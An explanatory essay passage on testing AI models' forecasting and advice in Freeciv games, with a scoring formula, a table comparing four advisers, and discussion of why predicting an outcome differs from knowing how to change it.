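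Capture = 1 − Σ|predicted effect − actual effect| / Σ|actual effect|

A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no effect scores 0. If a change adds two cities and the model predicts five, the score is 1 − 3/2 = −0.5. In the main setting, all eleven models scored below zero, and nine of them below −0.3. Chance differences between the runs limit the best achievable score to about 0.39, but they can't explain negative scores, because a model could always have scored 0 by predicting no effect. Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but they overreacted. They changed their forecasts about as much after placebo changes, which had little or no relevant effect, as after real ones.

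### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A forecaster could get all ten pairs of coalition negotiations right, without leaks and against well-matched alternatives, by noticing that parties close to a deal book a hall for the signing ceremony. The booking is an excellent sign of success but doesn't cause it, so booking a hall for the ten negotiations that failed wouldn't have saved them. Influencing a negotiation requires knowing what would change the parties' minds, which the test doesn't measure.

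De Neufville similarly argues that people who use forecasts to make decisions need to know why something is likely and what would make it more or less so, and that it is hard to know what to do with the probability of a single outcome.

Li, Yu and colleagues tested whether models that forecast well also give good advice. The same AI player drew up plans in 36 Freeciv worlds, and four models suggested improvements. The researchers then ran each plan four times, for 20 turns each. In the table, the first three columns of figures show how much of the gap between a simple baseline and the estimated maximum each model closed. The last column shows how much the model's advice changed the player's game score, compared with letting the player review its own plan.

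| Adviser | Ordinary forecasts | Hidden traits and rules | Effects of changes | Change in game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 36.6% | 2.8% | 26.7% | −0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33.5% | 19.7% | 37.7% | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 29.7% | 26.0% | 19.0% | +1.40 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 24.1% | 12.3% | 19.7% | +0.19 |

Kimi K3 was the best of the four advisers at ordinary forecasting but gave the worst advice. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that good advice depends more on inferring hidden traits and predicting the effects of actions than on ordinary forecasting. The figures fit the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The advisers rank in the same order for inferring hidden traits and rules as they do for advice, whereas Sol gave the best advice despite scoring lowest at predicting effects. But four advisers can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a perfect match on one of three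 measures could easily be a coincidence.

Individual games show more clearly what useful advice involved. In one, the player had misread a conditional probability of losing as a certainty. Opus corrected the mistake and had the player spend its remaining gold on a single fortified defender, which saved two cities. Sol once recommended raising taxes to pay for defences against an attack that never came, and the player lost research as a result. Both decisions required judging what the opponent intended and what the player would give up by taking a precaution.

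Influencing people may be harder still. Freeciv's built-in players follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt. A party leader who notices someone trying to steer the talks can change position in response.
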